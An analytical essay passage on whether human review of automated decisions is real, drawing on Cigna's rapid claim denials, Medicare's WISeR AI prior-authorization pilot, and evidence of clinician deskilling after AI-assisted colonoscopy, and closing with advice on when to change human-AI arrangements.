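The time a person spends on each case can be short enough to show that they aren't really reviewing it. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large US health insurer. The software checked whether each claim was for a test that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software put the claim in a batch for one of the company's doctors to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

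A doctor had to sign off on each denial, so a human was in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. But the review was nominal, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna objected that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, that it speeds up payment of routine claims, and that it applies only after treatment and so denies nobody care. The first point is fair but doesn't help the company much, because the weakness was in the review and would have been the same with more advanced software. The last point overlooks that patients could still be left with the bill. A better argument would be that matching codes needs no medical judgement. But then Cigna should have automated the denials openly, where the law and its own policies allowed that, instead of having doctors sign them.

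ProPublica also found a company document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 are never challenged. An insurer that judged its accuracy by the number of denials overturned would look excellent no matter how the doctors reviewed claims.

Leaders of a congressional committee asked Cigna for records in 2023, and patients in California sued the company the same year. A federal judge let parts of their case go ahead in 2025. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* notes that several large insurers have faced congressional investigations and lawsuits over denials based on AI tools, which often operated without human oversight. Even California's rule that a clinician must decide on medical necessity sets no minimum time for the review.

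### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance for older people, Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, now have to ask first. A private company in each state uses AI to assess the requests and earns a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay.

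CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS audits the companies, cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions, and pays nothing for refusals later overturned.

Much of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes roughly the first thousand pages. Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and one, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Poor quality scores cut a company's pay by only 5–10%. Losing the fee after an appeal is a stronger penalty, but it applies only when somebody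 appeals.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the clinicians are rubber-stamping. It could also reflect a strict AI and careful reviewers, or many weak requests. Approval figures from Texas are more informative. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If those figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had not passed at first, or 58%. These physicians clearly changed outcomes, which Cigna's can hardly ever have done. But the 58% also means that most of the requests held back should have gone through, so those patients waited unnecessarily. The figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show whether the physicians were right about the 16 of every 38 they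 didn't approve.

In Oklahoma, the company Humata says that it approves 88% of requests immediately, and that a physician and a nurse review the rest and approve many of them. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports this response and also quotes an unnamed engineer at one of the companies, who says that CMS employees make the final decisions. If the engineer is right, an audit of the companies' clinicians would miss those employees.

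CMS did find problems through its own monitoring. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson (2026) describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Virtix that it saw "denial patterns that raise questions", and told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog. CMS said Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

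The missing letters show why it matters what endpoint a monitoring system uses when it measures delays. CMS said decisions took one to about three days. The office of Rep. DelBene of Washington state (2026) objected that this seems to measure only the company's part of the process and not the wait until the doctor receives the answer. According to figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, published by Sen. Cantwell's office, approval of urgent requests took 15 to 20 days, compared with one day before the pilot. Both sets of figures could be accurate, but only the hospitals' figures describe the patient's wait.

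The pilot has reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the others. Over six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so the approval requirement probably caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter. The researchers also could not tell whether the treatments patients missed would have been wasteful, which is the outcome to measure for a programme meant to cut waste.

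In October EFF published another 800 pages. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports EFF's concern about whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the AI. CMS could address this concern by publishing, for each company, how often clinicians overturn a proposed refusal and how long their reviews take. It could also send a random sample of refusals and approvals to outside clinicians who don't see the AI's output and earn nothing by refusing.

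### Skills that people stop using

The arrangement itself can also make reviewers worse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than before. Watching the machine doesn't make up for the lost practice, because people can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

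The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

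| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes can't explain it.

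But lost skill is only one possible cause. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres' examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The last row shows that doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier, whereas other trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors lost skill so quickly that the loss outweighed the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. A study could separate these explanations by giving the AI to a random half of the doctors and testing all of them without it before and after.

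A centre that wants to watch for this itself needs about 825 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. If centres as busy as these four did a tenth of their examinations without AI, they would need a year and a half to collect that many.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable, and few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. Unaided skill matters when the AI may be unavailable or when someone is supposed to catch its errors. Most configurations that include a person rely on that person to take over from the AI or to catch its errors. Vara's automatic return to human reading, for example, depends on radiologists still being able to read the mammograms they had stopped seeing. Regular sessions without AI keep people in practice and supply the blind cases that the agency already needs for monitoring.

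### When to change the configuration

An organisation should decide what would make it give the AI more or less to do before the arrangement is in use, because after that there is usually a reason to delay the change.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors on 1,000 old claims with known answers, and its replacement makes 30, 20 of them on claims the old version got right. The replacement is better overall, but reviewers who had learned where to look for the old version's errors will now look in the wrong places. The agency can run the new version alongside the old one for a month, without letting it affect decisions, and then repeat its tests of people and AI together. The results may favour less review or more. In the GPT-5.6 Sol projection, giving people the final say on every claim went from harmless to harmful only because the model improved.

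A shift in the cases, such as the new form in the earlier example or a new group of claimants, calls for a temporary return to caseworkers. A sudden change in the share of claims that the AI approves calls for the same response. The agency doesn't need to wait for proof of harm, since a few weeks of extra review are a small burden compared with thousands of wrong decisions.

**Outcomes outside the limits.** Frequent checks create false alarms. If an agency tests its error rate every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will have at least one in 46% of years. After a first alarm, it can add reviewers and draw a second sample, then change the arrangement permanently only if the second sample confirms the first. The agency needs more evidence to increase the AI's autonomy than to reduce it. If it keeps testing until the AI passes, it will eventually approve a bad one, so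 it should set the number of cases and the test date in advance.

When reviewers no longer improve results, as in North's case, the agency should first try to repair the review, for instance by giving people more time, better information or fewer claims. If they still spoil more answers than they correct, and the two kinds of error are about equally serious, the review isn't protecting anyone. Letting the AI decide alone would cut North's errors from 70 to 50, but if caseworkers working without AI would make only 40, the agency should go back to them. It may also have to keep a person involved for legal reasons, or so that claimants have someone to appeal to.

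Whichever way the agency moves, it can leave a random 5% of claims under the old arrangement for the first few months. If errors rise in both groups, the claims have probably become harder. If errors rise only under the new arrangement, the agency should go back to the old one.
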